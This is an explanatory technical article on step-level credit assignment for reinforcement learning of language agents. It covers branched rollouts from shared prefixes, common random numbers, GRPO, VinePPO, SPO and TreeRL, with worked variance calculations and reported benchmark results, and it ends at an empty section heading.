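# Shared-prefix branched rollouts for step-level credit in language agents

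## What problem do branched rollouts address?

A language agent is a language model that works through a task by acting: it writes a search query or a command, reads what comes back, and decides what to do next. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour behind good scores more likely. The score usually arrives only once, at the end. Working out which of the agent's decisions earned it is the *credit assignment problem*, and branched rollouts are one answer to it: go back to a point inside an attempt, do something different there, play on to the end, and compare. ("Rollout" is the field's word for letting an agent run.)

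### One search task in four steps

A good running example is the question "In which city was the founder of Cedar Museum born?", from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Answering it requires both a passage that names the founder, Mara Lin, and a second passage that gives her birthplace, Bellhaven.

Suppose an agent tries this in four steps. It searches for the museum's founder and finds Mara Lin. It searches for Mara Lin's birthplace and gets two passages, one about the founder and one about another person with the same name. It opens the second passage. Then it answers with the wrong city, and the grader returns a fail.

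One complete attempt like this, from the prompt to the graded result, is an *episode*. Each decision is a *step*, which is one model turn with its tool call or, if the model has no tools, one segment of written reasoning. The *prefix* of a step is everything before it, including the state of the agent's environment. The grader's score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is the *outcome reward*, R.

Three more quantities describe what a step is worth. The value V of a prefix is the expected outcome if the agent carries on from there in its usual way; run it a thousand times from that point, and V is about the share of passes. The action value Q is the same expectation once the agent has taken a particular step. The *advantage* is Q minus V, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe as a measure of whether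 an action beats the policy's default behaviour. (The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing steps: here, the model and the probabilities it assigns.)

Some invented numbers help. Say that after the first search the agent is equally likely to look up Mara Lin's birthplace, which leads to a pass 80% of the time, or to search for the museum again, which leads to a pass 20% of the time. Then V is 0.5, and the advantages of the two queries are +0.3 and −0.3. Filling in the other steps in the same way gives:

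| Step | What the agent does | V before | Q after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the museum's founder | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Searches for Mara Lin's birthplace | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 3 | Opens the passage about the namesake | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Answers with the wrong city | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The episode failed because of step 3; the first two steps were good. The advantages add up to −0.40, which is the difference between the result (0) and the expected result at the start (0.40). They account for the whole difference only because the tools in this example always return the same thing for the same query. If the search engine could fail at random, part of the difference would not come from any step.

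### From outcomes to updates

Training needs a rule that turns outcomes into changes in the model. The standard rule is the policy gradient, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, write for tool-using agents in essentially this form:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here J is the expected outcome, θ the model's parameters, and π(aₜ | hₜ) the probability of taking step aₜ after prefix hₜ. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) makes that step more likely. After each episode, training raises the probability of every step taken if the outcome beat some reference level b, and lowers it if the outcome fell short. Averaged over many episodes, these updates point in the direction that raises the expected outcome fastest.

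The reference level b is the *baseline*, and the surprising thing about it is how little it matters on average. Fix a prefix h and average the push over all the steps the policy might take there:

Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the agent's possible next steps always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, and multiplying each change by the same number b keeps the sum at zero. Subtracting a baseline b therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, provided that b is the same whichever step the agent takes. Schulman and colleagues prove that b may depend on anything that came before the step.

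The baseline b must not depend on the step itself. Meng and colleagues give an example in which an agent picks 0 or 1 and the outcome R equals the pick. The agent should learn to pick 1, but if the baseline is the pick itself, R − b is always zero and the agent learns nothing.

A baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average. With b = 0, training reinforces every step of a passing episode, and a failing episode contributes nothing to the update. With b = V, a step gets credit only for the difference between the return that followed it and the return expected beforehand. According to Schulman and colleagues, replacing R − b with the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

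### How GRPO scores an episode

The usual choice for training language agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As described in *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GRPO runs a group of episodes from the same prompt (eight in *ProCAP*). It subtracts the group's mean outcome from each episode's outcome and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then assigns the result to every token the model wrote in that episode.

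Suppose three of the eight episodes pass. Each passing episode scores +1.21 and each failing one −0.72, so all four steps of the failed museum episode get −0.72. The search for Mara Lin's birthplace, the best step in the episode, gets the same penalty as opening the wrong passage.

In a luckier attempt, the agent wastes its second step by searching for the museum again, but the results happen to include a profile of the founder that mentions Bellhaven, and the episode passes. The repeated search is credited with +1.21, although its advantage is −0.3.

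Both errors occur in practice. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) includes a case study from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. GRPO assigned −2.50 to every action in a failed episode that had reached two milestones, and +7.50 to every action in a successful episode that contained a needless detour. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in search agents.

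None of this makes GRPO wrong on average. Without the division by the standard deviation, and with a baseline of 0.40, the value at the start of the task, the birthplace query receives an average credit of 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 over many episodes, and the repeated museum search receives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. These credits differ by 0.6, as do the two steps' advantages. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) shows that including an episode's own outcome in the group mean shrinks the expected gradient slightly (by an eighth for a group of eight) without changing its direction, but that dividing by the standard deviation breaks this guarantee because the divisor depends on the outcome it rescales. The main problem is noise. One birthplace query in five still ends in a failed episode and receives a penalty, which averages out only over a large number of other episodes.

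Long episodes make this worse. Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts agent episodes at ten to over a hundred turns and cites a software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang gives a rough argument that the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of steps that share one baseline.

GRPO also gets no training signal from outcomes when every episode in a group has the same result. If all eight episodes fail, for example, every score is zero. For an agent that solves a task one time in twenty, this happens in about two out of three groups.

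The usual alternative is a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict V from the prefix and is often about as large as the agent. A good critic would distinguish the four steps of the museum episode. But the critic's errors bias the training signal, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because more data will not remove it. Tao and colleagues call critic learning brittle, particularly for long agent tasks, because rewards are sparse, every tool result changes the state, and failed episodes can still contain useful steps.

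### Two kinds of luck

A branched rollout estimates a step's value by experiment rather than prediction. How much of the randomness in an episode the experiment can control depends on where that randomness comes from.

*Policy noise* is the randomness in the model's own choices. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a random draw selects one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the selected token as a deterministic function of the text so far, the model, and a batch of random numbers. An experimenter can then record and reuse the random numbers.

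*Environment noise* is everything random outside the model. Sakib's examples, from a simulated back office, include failed tool calls, rate limits, stale data, and a grader that sometimes marks correct work as a failure. The random draws in the model and the environment together determine the episode.

Policy noise led the museum agent to open the passage about the namesake, since the same model at the same point would usually have opened the right one. If the search engine had timed out instead, that would have been environment noise, and no step would deserve the blame. GRPO combines both kinds of noise into one score. A developer who runs the model can control its sampling draws, but can control the environment's draws only if the environment is a simulator or something close to it.

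### Same prefix, then same luck

The central idea comes in two stages.

The first approach is to resample from a shared prefix. We return to the point just before step 2 in the *realised episode*, the one the agent actually produced, and start a *branch* there. In this branch, we have the agent search for the museum again instead of looking up Mara Lin's birthplace, then let the same policy continue to the end. The two continuations have an identical past, so nothing before step 2 can explain a difference between their results. Several estimators can turn such differences into step credit.

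Branches that share a prefix can still differ because of luck after they split. With one fresh continuation after each of the two queries and the numbers above, the better query wins 64% of the time, ties 32% of the time and loses 4% of the time. That is a decent signal, but one query in this example is four times as likely to succeed as the other. Most steps matter much less, so most of the differences between their branches are luck.

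The second stage therefore gives both continuations the same remaining random draws. If the search engine times out on a particular request in one continuation, it also times out on that request in the other. Simulation practitioners call this *common random numbers*. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) had already combined branching with common random numbers in a "vine" procedure for simulated robots and Atari games. The procedure runs a few trunk episodes, picks states along them, tries several actions from each state, and uses the same random number sequence for every rollout from that state.

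Sharing draws does not change what the comparison measures on average. As Meng and colleagues point out, each branch on its own must still behave exactly as it would with fresh draws. Sharing changes only the dependence between the two branches, and therefore the noise in their difference. At best, it would remove the 4% of reversals.

### What "all other randomness held fixed" can mean

The phrase means that the supply of random numbers stays fixed, though the events those numbers produce can differ. Once step 2 changes, the agent reads different search results, writes different text and calls different tools. Forcing it to repeat its original later steps would defeat the purpose, because a step's value depends partly on what the agent can do afterwards. Sakib describes the coupling as aligning outside randomness without forcing identical trajectories.

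Even with the same seed, two runs of a simulation can assign different random numbers to the same event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this by adding a vaccine with zero efficacy to a simulated epidemic. The vaccine should change nothing, but the program now makes one extra random draw per vaccinated person to check whether it worked. If all draws come from a single stream, every later event receives a different number from the one it had before. One extra search in one branch of the museum task would have the same effect.

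The remedy is to attach each random draw to an event ("agent i contacts agent j at time t") rather than to a position in the sequence of draws. For a search agent, the event might be the first request for a given page. If both branches request that page, they get the same draw.

Some events happen in only one branch. If the museum agent opens Mara Lin's biography in one branch but never in the other, that event has no match. Buffalo and colleagues reasonably treat such events as having no counterpart, so two branches share less randomness the further they drift apart. Matching is also difficult for the model's own tokens. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the original text's noise values when generating an altered version, but the same noise can select a different token when the probabilities change. The experimenter therefore partly decides which draw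 belongs with which event. That decision can change the result of a single pair of branches, though not the average over many pairs.

### Going back

All of this assumes that one can return to the prefix. This is fairly easy for a model that reasons in text with no tools, because one can feed the text up to that point back in and sample again. An agent's prefix also includes the state of its environment. Li and colleagues call an environment *forkable* if its state can be saved and restored so that any fixed sequence of actions, up to a given length, has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. If the environment is deterministic, the results must be identical.

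The transcript alone may not be enough to restart a run from the same point. Meng and colleagues separate the history that the agent can see from hidden state, such as tool counters and the identity of the search index, and their snapshots have to save both. Zhang likewise warns that feeding the text back in, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring a checkpoint of the external environment are not equivalent. If a branch starts with the right transcript but the wrong environment state, its result reflects that mismatch as well as the changed step.

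Some environments are harder to restore than others. A sandboxed code repository can be reset to an earlier commit, but a live website may have changed in the meantime, and a sent email cannot be undone.

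## How does a branch from a shared prefix measure the credit of a step?

The vine procedure in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* already had most of the parts that later methods use. It was meant to give a training algorithm good estimates of Q. The procedure tries K actions at each branch point along a trunk episode, follows each with a short continuation, and uses the return of that continuation as the estimate Q̂ for the action.

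If there are only a few possible actions, the procedure can try them all, and a state s then contributes

L(θ) = Σₖ π(aₖ | s) Q̂(s, aₖ)

to the quantity that training maximises. As with any baseline, adding the same constant to every Q̂ at a state leaves the gradient unchanged. So only the differences between the K continuations matter, and feeding all K the same random numbers makes those differences more precise.

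Weighting by π(aₖ | s) also lets the experimenter choose actions with different probabilities than the policy would, because the weights restore the policy's own probabilities. On the Atari games, choosing actions uniformly at random worked well and sometimes explored better. Some later methods for language agents don't use these weights, which changes what they measure.

For the same number of Q estimates, the vine estimates advantages with much less noise than ordinary unbranched episodes do. But it needs far more simulator calls, and a simulator that can return to any state. It's unclear from the 2015 experiments whether the lower noise justifies these requirements. Both methods solved all the robot tasks. On seven Atari games, the vine scored higher on two (Breakout and Q*bert), lower on four and the same on Pong, but each game was run only once and scores vary widely between runs.

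Three estimators for language models are based on this idea. Below, h is the prefix, a is the step taken, R is the outcome of the realised episode, and p = π(a | h) is the probability the policy gave to a. An estimator is *unbiased* for a quantity if its average over many repetitions equals that quantity.

### Values before and after the step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, estimate V by brute force. They feed the text up to a given point back into the model, let it finish K times, and take the average outcome:

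V̂(h) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ), where ηₖ is the k-th continuation from h

They do this at every boundary between steps. The credit of step t is the change in the estimate across it:

Âₜ = V̂(hₜ₊₁) − V̂(hₜ)

The later prefix is the earlier one plus the step, so the first term estimates Q and the second estimates V. Their difference is an unbiased estimate of the advantage even with one continuation at each point, and more continuations only reduce the noise. The museum agent's birthplace query raises the chance of a pass from 0.5 to 0.8. With nine continuations at each point, the default in *VinePPO*, the estimate averages +0.3 with a standard error of 0.21. Its sign is therefore right most of the time, though this step is unusually important.

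Each V̂ is used to compute the credit of two steps, as the "after" value of one and the "before" value of the next. If the estimate between steps 2 and 3 is too high, step 2 gets too much credit and step 3 too little, by the same amount. These errors cancel when credit is summed over the whole episode, but they remain in the credit of each step.

Kazemnejad and colleagues derive the formula for a deterministic environment, such as plain-text reasoning, where adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. If a tool responds at random, the later prefix contains only one of its possible responses. For example, if the search engine times out after the birthplace query, V̂ drops and the query gets less credit. This makes the credit noisy, but it is still right on average because Q is the average of V over all the responses the tool might give. To remove the noise, the experimenter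 would have to start the "after" continuations just before the tool responds and repeat the call each time.

### The realised outcome minus one branch

A cheaper estimator reuses the outcome that the realised episode already has. Return to h, take some alternative step a′, play on to an outcome R′, and subtract:

D = R − R′

Li and colleagues use this difference as the credit of selected steps in their Counterfactual Rollout Replay for software-engineering agents. The first term is an unbiased estimate of Q. The quantity estimated by the second term depends entirely on how a′ is chosen.

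If a′ is a fresh draw from the policy, and may turn out to be the same step again, then R′ averages V and D is unbiased for the advantage. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, set up their estimator this way and describe the one from Li and colleagues as identical. It isn't quite. Li and colleagues throw away any alternative that matches the step taken, and they say plainly that their estimator therefore targets something else:

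C = Q(h, a) − M, where M is the average value of the *other* steps

C compares this step with its alternatives, whereas the advantage compares it with the policy's average, which includes the step itself. Even this result holds only if the step is fixed in advance, because choosing steps after seeing the episode gives some of them extra weight in training.

### Siblings from one prefix

In the third design no continuation has a special status. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) starts K continuations from one prefix, lets the policy draw the next step independently in each, and compares every outcome with the mean of the others:

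Âₖ = Rₖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} Rⱼ

Because the siblings' steps are drawn independently from the policy, the mean of the other siblings is a baseline with expected value V, and Âₖ is an unbiased estimate of the advantage of sibling k's step. If a search procedure selects siblings for promise or variety, their mean no longer estimates V.

This is the leave-one-out version of GRPO's group comparison, applied at a point inside the episode instead of at the prompt. *Branching Policy Optimization* calculates how much this change reduces the variance of the credit. It splits the variance of the outcome into σ², which comes from what happens after the branch point, and ν², which comes from differences in value between the prefixes that episodes reach by then. Comparing whole episodes gives a credit with variance K/(K − 1) × (σ² + ν²), while comparing siblings removes the ν² term and leaves K/(K −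 1) × σ², averaged over prefixes.

The museum task shows how large ν² can be. Just before the agent chooses between its two queries (values 0.8 and 0.2), the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The difference between the queries accounts for 0.09 of this, and chance after the query accounts for 0.16. Siblings that branch after the query have that query in common, so only the 0.16 remains when they are compared. Branching later removes more of the variance from the comparison.

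An easy mistake in a sibling estimator is to include sibling k's own outcome in the mean. This multiplies the credit by (K − 1)/K, the same shrinkage that Sakib found in GRPO. The effect is larger in small sets, where a pair of siblings loses half its credit and a set of four loses a quarter. If some branch points have two siblings and others have eight, the error also distorts the steps' relative weights.

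Uneven branching can also bias the estimate. Suppose a step leads to two equally likely follow-ups with values 0.8 and 0.2, so the step's Q is 0.5. If the first follow-up has branched into three endings and the second has only one, the average over all four endings is 0.65. *CARL* (2025) finds this bias in an earlier method, ARPO, which pools every episode that passes through a token. The remedy is to average the endings under each follow-up first, then average the two results. *CARL* shows that averaging one level at a time in this way keeps the estimate unbiased at every edge of the tree, provided that the policy sampled each child.

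The last error is in the update, which can be biased even when the credit for each step is unbiased. If training uses a plain sum over all the siblings, one shared prefix with sixteen endings has the text after the branch point counted sixteen times and the text before it once. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) measured the effect on a frozen language model of 1.7 billion parameters, using unbiased advantage estimates. Without extra endings, the gradient had a relative bias of 0.125 against a finite reference. With fifteen extra endings, the bias of the plain sum rose to 0.488, while a version that corrects for the repeated counting stayed between 0.122 and 0.126. The plain sum had lower variance because it uses more text, but in one comparison its total squared error was ten times as large (0.240 against 0.024).

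Kazemnejad et al. and Li et al. avoid the issue by training only on the realised episode. They use the branches to estimate credit and then discard them.

### When the alternative has to be different

Excluding the step taken changes the target, though it avoids using a branch to try the same step again. The change is easy to work out if the alternatives otherwise follow the policy, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

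The value of the prefix is an average over the step taken, which has probability p, and all the others, which share the remaining 1 − p:

V = p Q + (1 − p) M

Subtracting both sides from Q gives

Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − M)

So the advantage is the contrast multiplied by 1 − p. The museum agent's two queries are equally likely, so p = 0.5. The contrast is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the advantage is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

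Without the correction, the contrast always has the right sign but overstates the size of the advantage, by about a ninth for a step that the policy takes 10% of the time and tenfold for one it takes 90% of the time. This happens because the baseline depends on the step taken, since each step has a different set of alternatives.

With only two possible steps, the errors happen to combine into a gradient that is exactly twice as large and points in the right direction. With three, the direction changes too. Some more invented numbers:

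| Query | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −0.61 |

B is the best query and has the largest advantage, but the contrast ranks A first because A's alternatives include the hopeless C half the time, while B's are mostly A. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per query and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The true gradient then gives B 27% of the total upward push. The uncorrected contrast gives B 1.4% and nearly all the rest to A, which the agent already prefers.

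There are two simple ways to correct this. One is to multiply D by 1 − p, where p is the product of the model's token probabilities. The other is to allow repeats and record a zero for each one without running the branch, because two continuations after the same step have the same expected outcome. Surio and colleagues use the second method.

The chance that a fresh draw repeats the step taken is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible steps. In the paper's search agents, repeats made up 5.2% of the alternatives early in training and 29.4% late, as the policy concentrated its probability on fewer steps. An uncorrected contrast therefore drifts further from the advantage as training goes on.

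For Counterfactual Rollout Replay, the factor 1 − p is only approximately right. Li and colleagues sample alternatives at a temperature of 0.7 and training episodes at 0.6. The higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, so the alternatives don't quite follow the policy. Their method skips steps where the model is nearly certain, which removes the worst cases of inflation.

### How many pairs does a small difference need?

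Most steps matter less than the museum agent's choice of query. Take a step that leads to a pass 55% of the time and an alternative that leads to one 45% of the time, and run one continuation after each with independent luck. The difference D can come out in three ways:

- The step taken passes and the alternative fails, with probability 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. The pair points the right way.
- The step taken fails and the alternative passes, with probability 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20. The pair points the wrong way.
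- Both pass or both fail, with probability 0.495. The pair is a tie.

About half of all pairs therefore say nothing about which step is better. Of the rest, two in five favour the worse step.

The variance of a difference between independent outcomes is the sum of their variances:

Var(D) = 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495

(That this equals the probability of a tie is an accident of the numbers.) The standard deviation of one pair is about 0.70, seven times the gap of 0.1 that we want to see. Averaging n pairs gives a standard error of √(0.495/n). For the gap to equal two standard errors,

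n = 4 × 0.495 / 0.1² = 198

It takes about 198 pairs, or nearly 400 continuations, to see a ten-point difference at one step of one episode. With that many pairs, the average difference has the right sign about 98% of the time, but the measured gap exceeds two standard errors only about half the time. The number of pairs required grows with the inverse square of the gap, so success rates of 0.51 and 0.49 require about 5,000 pairs.

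If the alternative step is a fresh draw from the policy, 0.45 is V and the gap of 0.1 is the advantage. If the alternative had to differ from the step taken, the gap is a contrast and must be multiplied by 1 − p to give the advantage.

Training does not require 198 pairs at every step, because each update sums credits from many steps and unbiased errors tend to cancel in the sum. The calculation gives the amount of averaging needed, whether it happens at one step or across thousands. Coupling the two continuations would change only the variance and leave the gap at 0.1.

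### Why extra baseline runs stop helping

An obvious way to reduce the noise is to run more alternatives. Keep the realised outcome R, run m independent branches with steps drawn from the policy, and subtract their average. For given h and a, the variance is

Var(R − R̄′) = Q(1 − Q) + V(1 − V)/m

Adding branches shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. R is a single pass or fail, so it includes the randomness of everything the agent did after the step, however precisely V is estimated. Surio and colleagues prove that, in general, the variance never falls below that of the realised outcome given the step, no matter how many baseline rollouts one adds.

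With the numbers above, the floor is 0.2475, a standard deviation of about 0.50 against a gap of 0.1. What gets below it is rerunning the step that the agent *did* take. The same extra continuations can go either entirely into the baseline or evenly into pairs, with the realised outcome serving as one half of the first pair:

| Extra continuations | Variance, all in the baseline | Variance, split into pairs |
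|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.248 |
| 9 | 0.275 | 0.099 |
| 99 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

The pairs do better from three extra continuations on, and by ninety-nine they do better by a factor of twenty-five. The estimator in *VinePPO* has no such floor either, because it estimates the value after the step from fresh continuations rather than from the original one. Sibling scores do have this floor, since each includes that sibling's own outcome. Training on all the siblings averages over the randomness in their outcomes in the update, but each sibling's credit stays as noisy as before.

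New episodes also bring new values of R, so the floor does not in itself hinder training. But it usually makes a fourth or fifth baseline branch at the same step a poor use of computing time.

Even the first branch can be a less accurate baseline than the mean outcome of the other seven episodes in a GRPO group, which requires no extra rollouts. The branch's outcome R′ is a single pass or fail, so its mean squared error as an estimate of V is V(1 − V). The group mean ignores the prefix and sits near the value at the start of the task, but it varies less because it averages seven outcomes. Suppose the starting value is 0.40. At a prefix with V = 0.45, the mean squared error is 0.248 for the branch and only 0.037 for the group mean. The branch is more accurate at the museum agent's last step, where the wrong passage has already cut V to 0.10. Its error there is 0.09, compared with 0.124 for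 the group mean.

One independent branch is therefore the better baseline only when the episode's prospects have changed a lot since the start. Li and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for a collection of steps, which is that the realised and branched outcomes must vary together strongly enough to offset the noise of using a single run. They call this condition a diagnostic and don't claim that it holds everywhere.

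## What has rollout-based value estimation shown in language-model reasoning?

Most of the evidence for step-level credit from rollouts comes from mathematics. A model that solves a problem in writing uses no tools, a program can check its final answer, and new rollouts can easily start from any point in the solution.

### VinePPO and the value network

This line of work started with VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues first posted in October 2024 and presented at ICML in 2025. They wanted to explain why GRPO and other methods with uniform credit often did about as well as methods with a critic, even though credit assignment is supposed to matter most when rewards arrive late. The standard method with a critic is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They argued that the critics, or value networks, were too inaccurate to be of much use, and that accurate credit would still help.

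VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with the before-and-after rollout averages described above and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It samples nine continuations at each boundary between steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each line of a solution is one step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a script first splits the solution at line breaks and punctuation, keeping formulas whole, then splits any piece longer than 100 characters again, for example at an equals sign. All the tokens in a step get that step's credit, and the training loss excludes steps with an estimated credit of zero.

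The experiments used two small models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. Each had already learned from the worked solutions in the training set. Every method then trained on 64 episodes per question. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Model and test set | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
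| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The PPO and VinePPO runs share settings tuned for PPO and differ only in how they estimate values. The gap between them, 1.2 to 4.9 points, is therefore a fairly clean measure of the benefit of better value estimates. PPO also beat GRPO in all four cases, so even a poor critic seems to have been better than none.

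The methods in the table trained on the same number of episodes but used different amounts of compute. A MATH solution has about eight steps, so VinePPO generates around seventy extra continuations for every episode it trains on. This raised the average time per training step from 312 to 583 seconds on the larger model and from 80 to 380 seconds on the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy 1.5 times faster on the larger model and 3 times faster on the smaller one. The figure for the smaller model deserves some caution, because Kazemnejad and colleagues report nine times fewer training steps, which at those average step times would make VinePPO only about 1.9 times faster. The table also doesn't show how GRPO would have performed with the extra compute.

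With RhoMath on MATH, even one continuation per boundary raised accuracy from PPO's 18.1% to 19.9%, while three gave 21.2% and nine gave 23.0%. A single pass or fail is a very poor estimate of any one value, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

Kazemnejad and colleagues investigated what was wrong with the critic by running 256 continuations from each of a set of prefixes taken from DeepSeekMath's MATH solutions, which gives each prefix's value to within about 0.03. The critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, and the nine-continuation estimates by 0.03. The critic's errors were also biased, and it often gave high values to prefixes that had almost no chance of success, even though its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in the values, a good result by the usual diagnostic.

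A second test, closer to what credit assignment requires, sampled five possible next steps from one prefix and checked whether each method gave the highest value to the best step. For most of training, the critic did little better than a random pick, while the rollout estimates were right most of the time. Apparently, a critic can explain a lot of variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one on the same problem.

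The critic's value estimates also became less accurate as a solution progressed, while the rollout estimates became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early prefixes are similar enough for the critic to rely on memorization, but later ones are too varied. Rollout estimates improve because the model's continuations differ less as it gets further into a solution.

These results come from one implementation of PPO on small models, and work on critics has continued. *TPPO* (2026) lists several attempts to improve critics without extra rollouts, including VAPO (2025), a training recipe aimed at biased values and very long solutions, and HL-Gauss PPO (2026), which trains the critic as a classifier. Estimating values from rollouts has not become standard practice either. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training of language models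 still gives every token a signal computed from the complete episode.

### Fewer boundaries

VinePPO's main problem is the number of continuations it must generate. A solution twice as long has about twice as many step boundaries, and the continuations from them are about twice as long, so the compute needed grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. That is tolerable for eight-step solutions, but not for models that reason over thousands of tokens. Two methods from 2025 reduce the compute in different ways.

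*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer boundaries. Many line breaks fall in stretches where the model is nearly certain of every token, so the value can hardly change there. The paper's SPO-chain method instead finds "cutpoints", tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, and starts a new segment after every five of them. In one example, a model pricing 24 maple trees at $300 each writes 600 × 300, and the wrong digit is a cutpoint. The method samples nine continuations from each boundary, as VinePPO does.

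SPO-chain also gives credit only to the cutpoints, on the reasoning that the other tokens were never really in doubt. This second change needs no rollouts at all, so it can be added to GRPO too. Guo and colleagues tested both combinations with RhoMath on GSM8K:

| Method | Credit to all tokens | Credit to cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Guo and colleagues report that their segment-rollout method scores 11 points higher than GRPO. But restricting GRPO's updates to uncertain tokens recovers 7.9 of those points with almost no extra computation, which puts GRPO level with VinePPO's 53.4. When both methods use the restriction, segment rollouts add 3.1 points. Guo and colleagues were surprised by how much the restriction helped, and suggest that skipping near-certain tokens may reduce overfitting.

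Segment length also affects performance. Placing a boundary after every two cutpoints worked only slightly better than placing one after every five, but placing one after every hundred worked much worse. On MATH with DeepSeekMath, SPO-chain matched VinePPO with far fewer boundaries, which suggests that many of VinePPO's rollouts were redundant.

### Reusing the rollouts

Both VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after using them to estimate values. For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues use a tree that starts from the question and branches six ways at each of three levels, producing 216 endings that share earlier text. They compute values from the endings upwards, giving each segment the average of its children's values. A segment's credit is its value minus the average for its siblings. They train on every segment with non-zero credit.

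They compared this SPO-tree with GRPO on a distilled reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Both trained first with a limit of 2,000 tokens per solution, where SPO-tree was ahead throughout at equal wall-clock time, and then with 4,000. The results on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, depend heavily on how much room the model has to answer:

| Token limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
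|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

When the model has plenty of tokens to work with, the difference between SPO-tree and GRPO nearly disappears. SPO-tree mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving problems it couldn't solve before. The comparison is also confounded, because SPO-tree gave credit only to uncertain tokens in these runs, while GRPO gave it to all of them. Restricting credit to uncertain tokens had by itself raised GRPO's score on GSM8K by almost 8 points, so we can't tell how much of the 11.6-point gap is due to the tree.

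*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead branches where the model is most uncertain. The model first writes six complete solutions. The method then finds the two tokens in each solution where the model's next-token probabilities had the highest entropy, and starts two new continuations from each of them. This gives thirty solutions for about as many generated tokens as sixteen independent ones (22,268 against 19,858 in one test). The thirty included at least one correct answer for 56.9% of problems, compared with 52.4% for the sixteen.

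The credit for a step is the sum of two differences. The first is the share of solutions passing through the step that are correct, minus the share correct among all thirty solutions. The second is that same share for the step minus the share for its parent. Hou and colleagues divide this credit by the square root of the number of solutions that pass through the step, because shared text appears in several training sequences.

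Both choices have problems described in the previous section. Pooling all the endings below a point gives too much weight to paths that branched again. If a solution forks at two places, the first fork has five endings below it, and three of them follow the original solution, even though it was only one of three draws from that point. The square-root weighting corrects only part of the repeated counting. Text shared by nine endings appears nine times with a weight of one third, so it still counts three times.

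TreeRL did better than training on independent solutions. Averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, it scored 44.5 against 41.6 with Qwen-2.5-14B, 29.3 against 27.2 with GLM-9B, and 65.8 against 64.5 with a distilled reasoning model. The comparison matched only the number of generated tokens. TreeRL trained on 480 solutions per update and the baseline on 256, and generating a tree took about twice as long as generating independent solutions because it happens in rounds.

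Most of TreeRL's advantage seems to come from getting more training text out of the same generation budget. In an ablation with the 14-billion-parameter model, Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 solutions, and the average fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below the baseline. Removing the comparison with the parent step, which is the local part of the credit, lowered the average by 1.3 points. The 16 solutions share prefixes and are probably less varied than 16 independent ones, so the 16-solution test may slightly understate the benefit of step credit.

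In these experiments, the cleanest estimates of what rollout credit adds in mathematics are VinePPO's margin over PPO and the 3.1 points that remain in the first comparison by Guo and colleagues. Both gains are real but much smaller than the headline gains.

### When a wrong step has a high value

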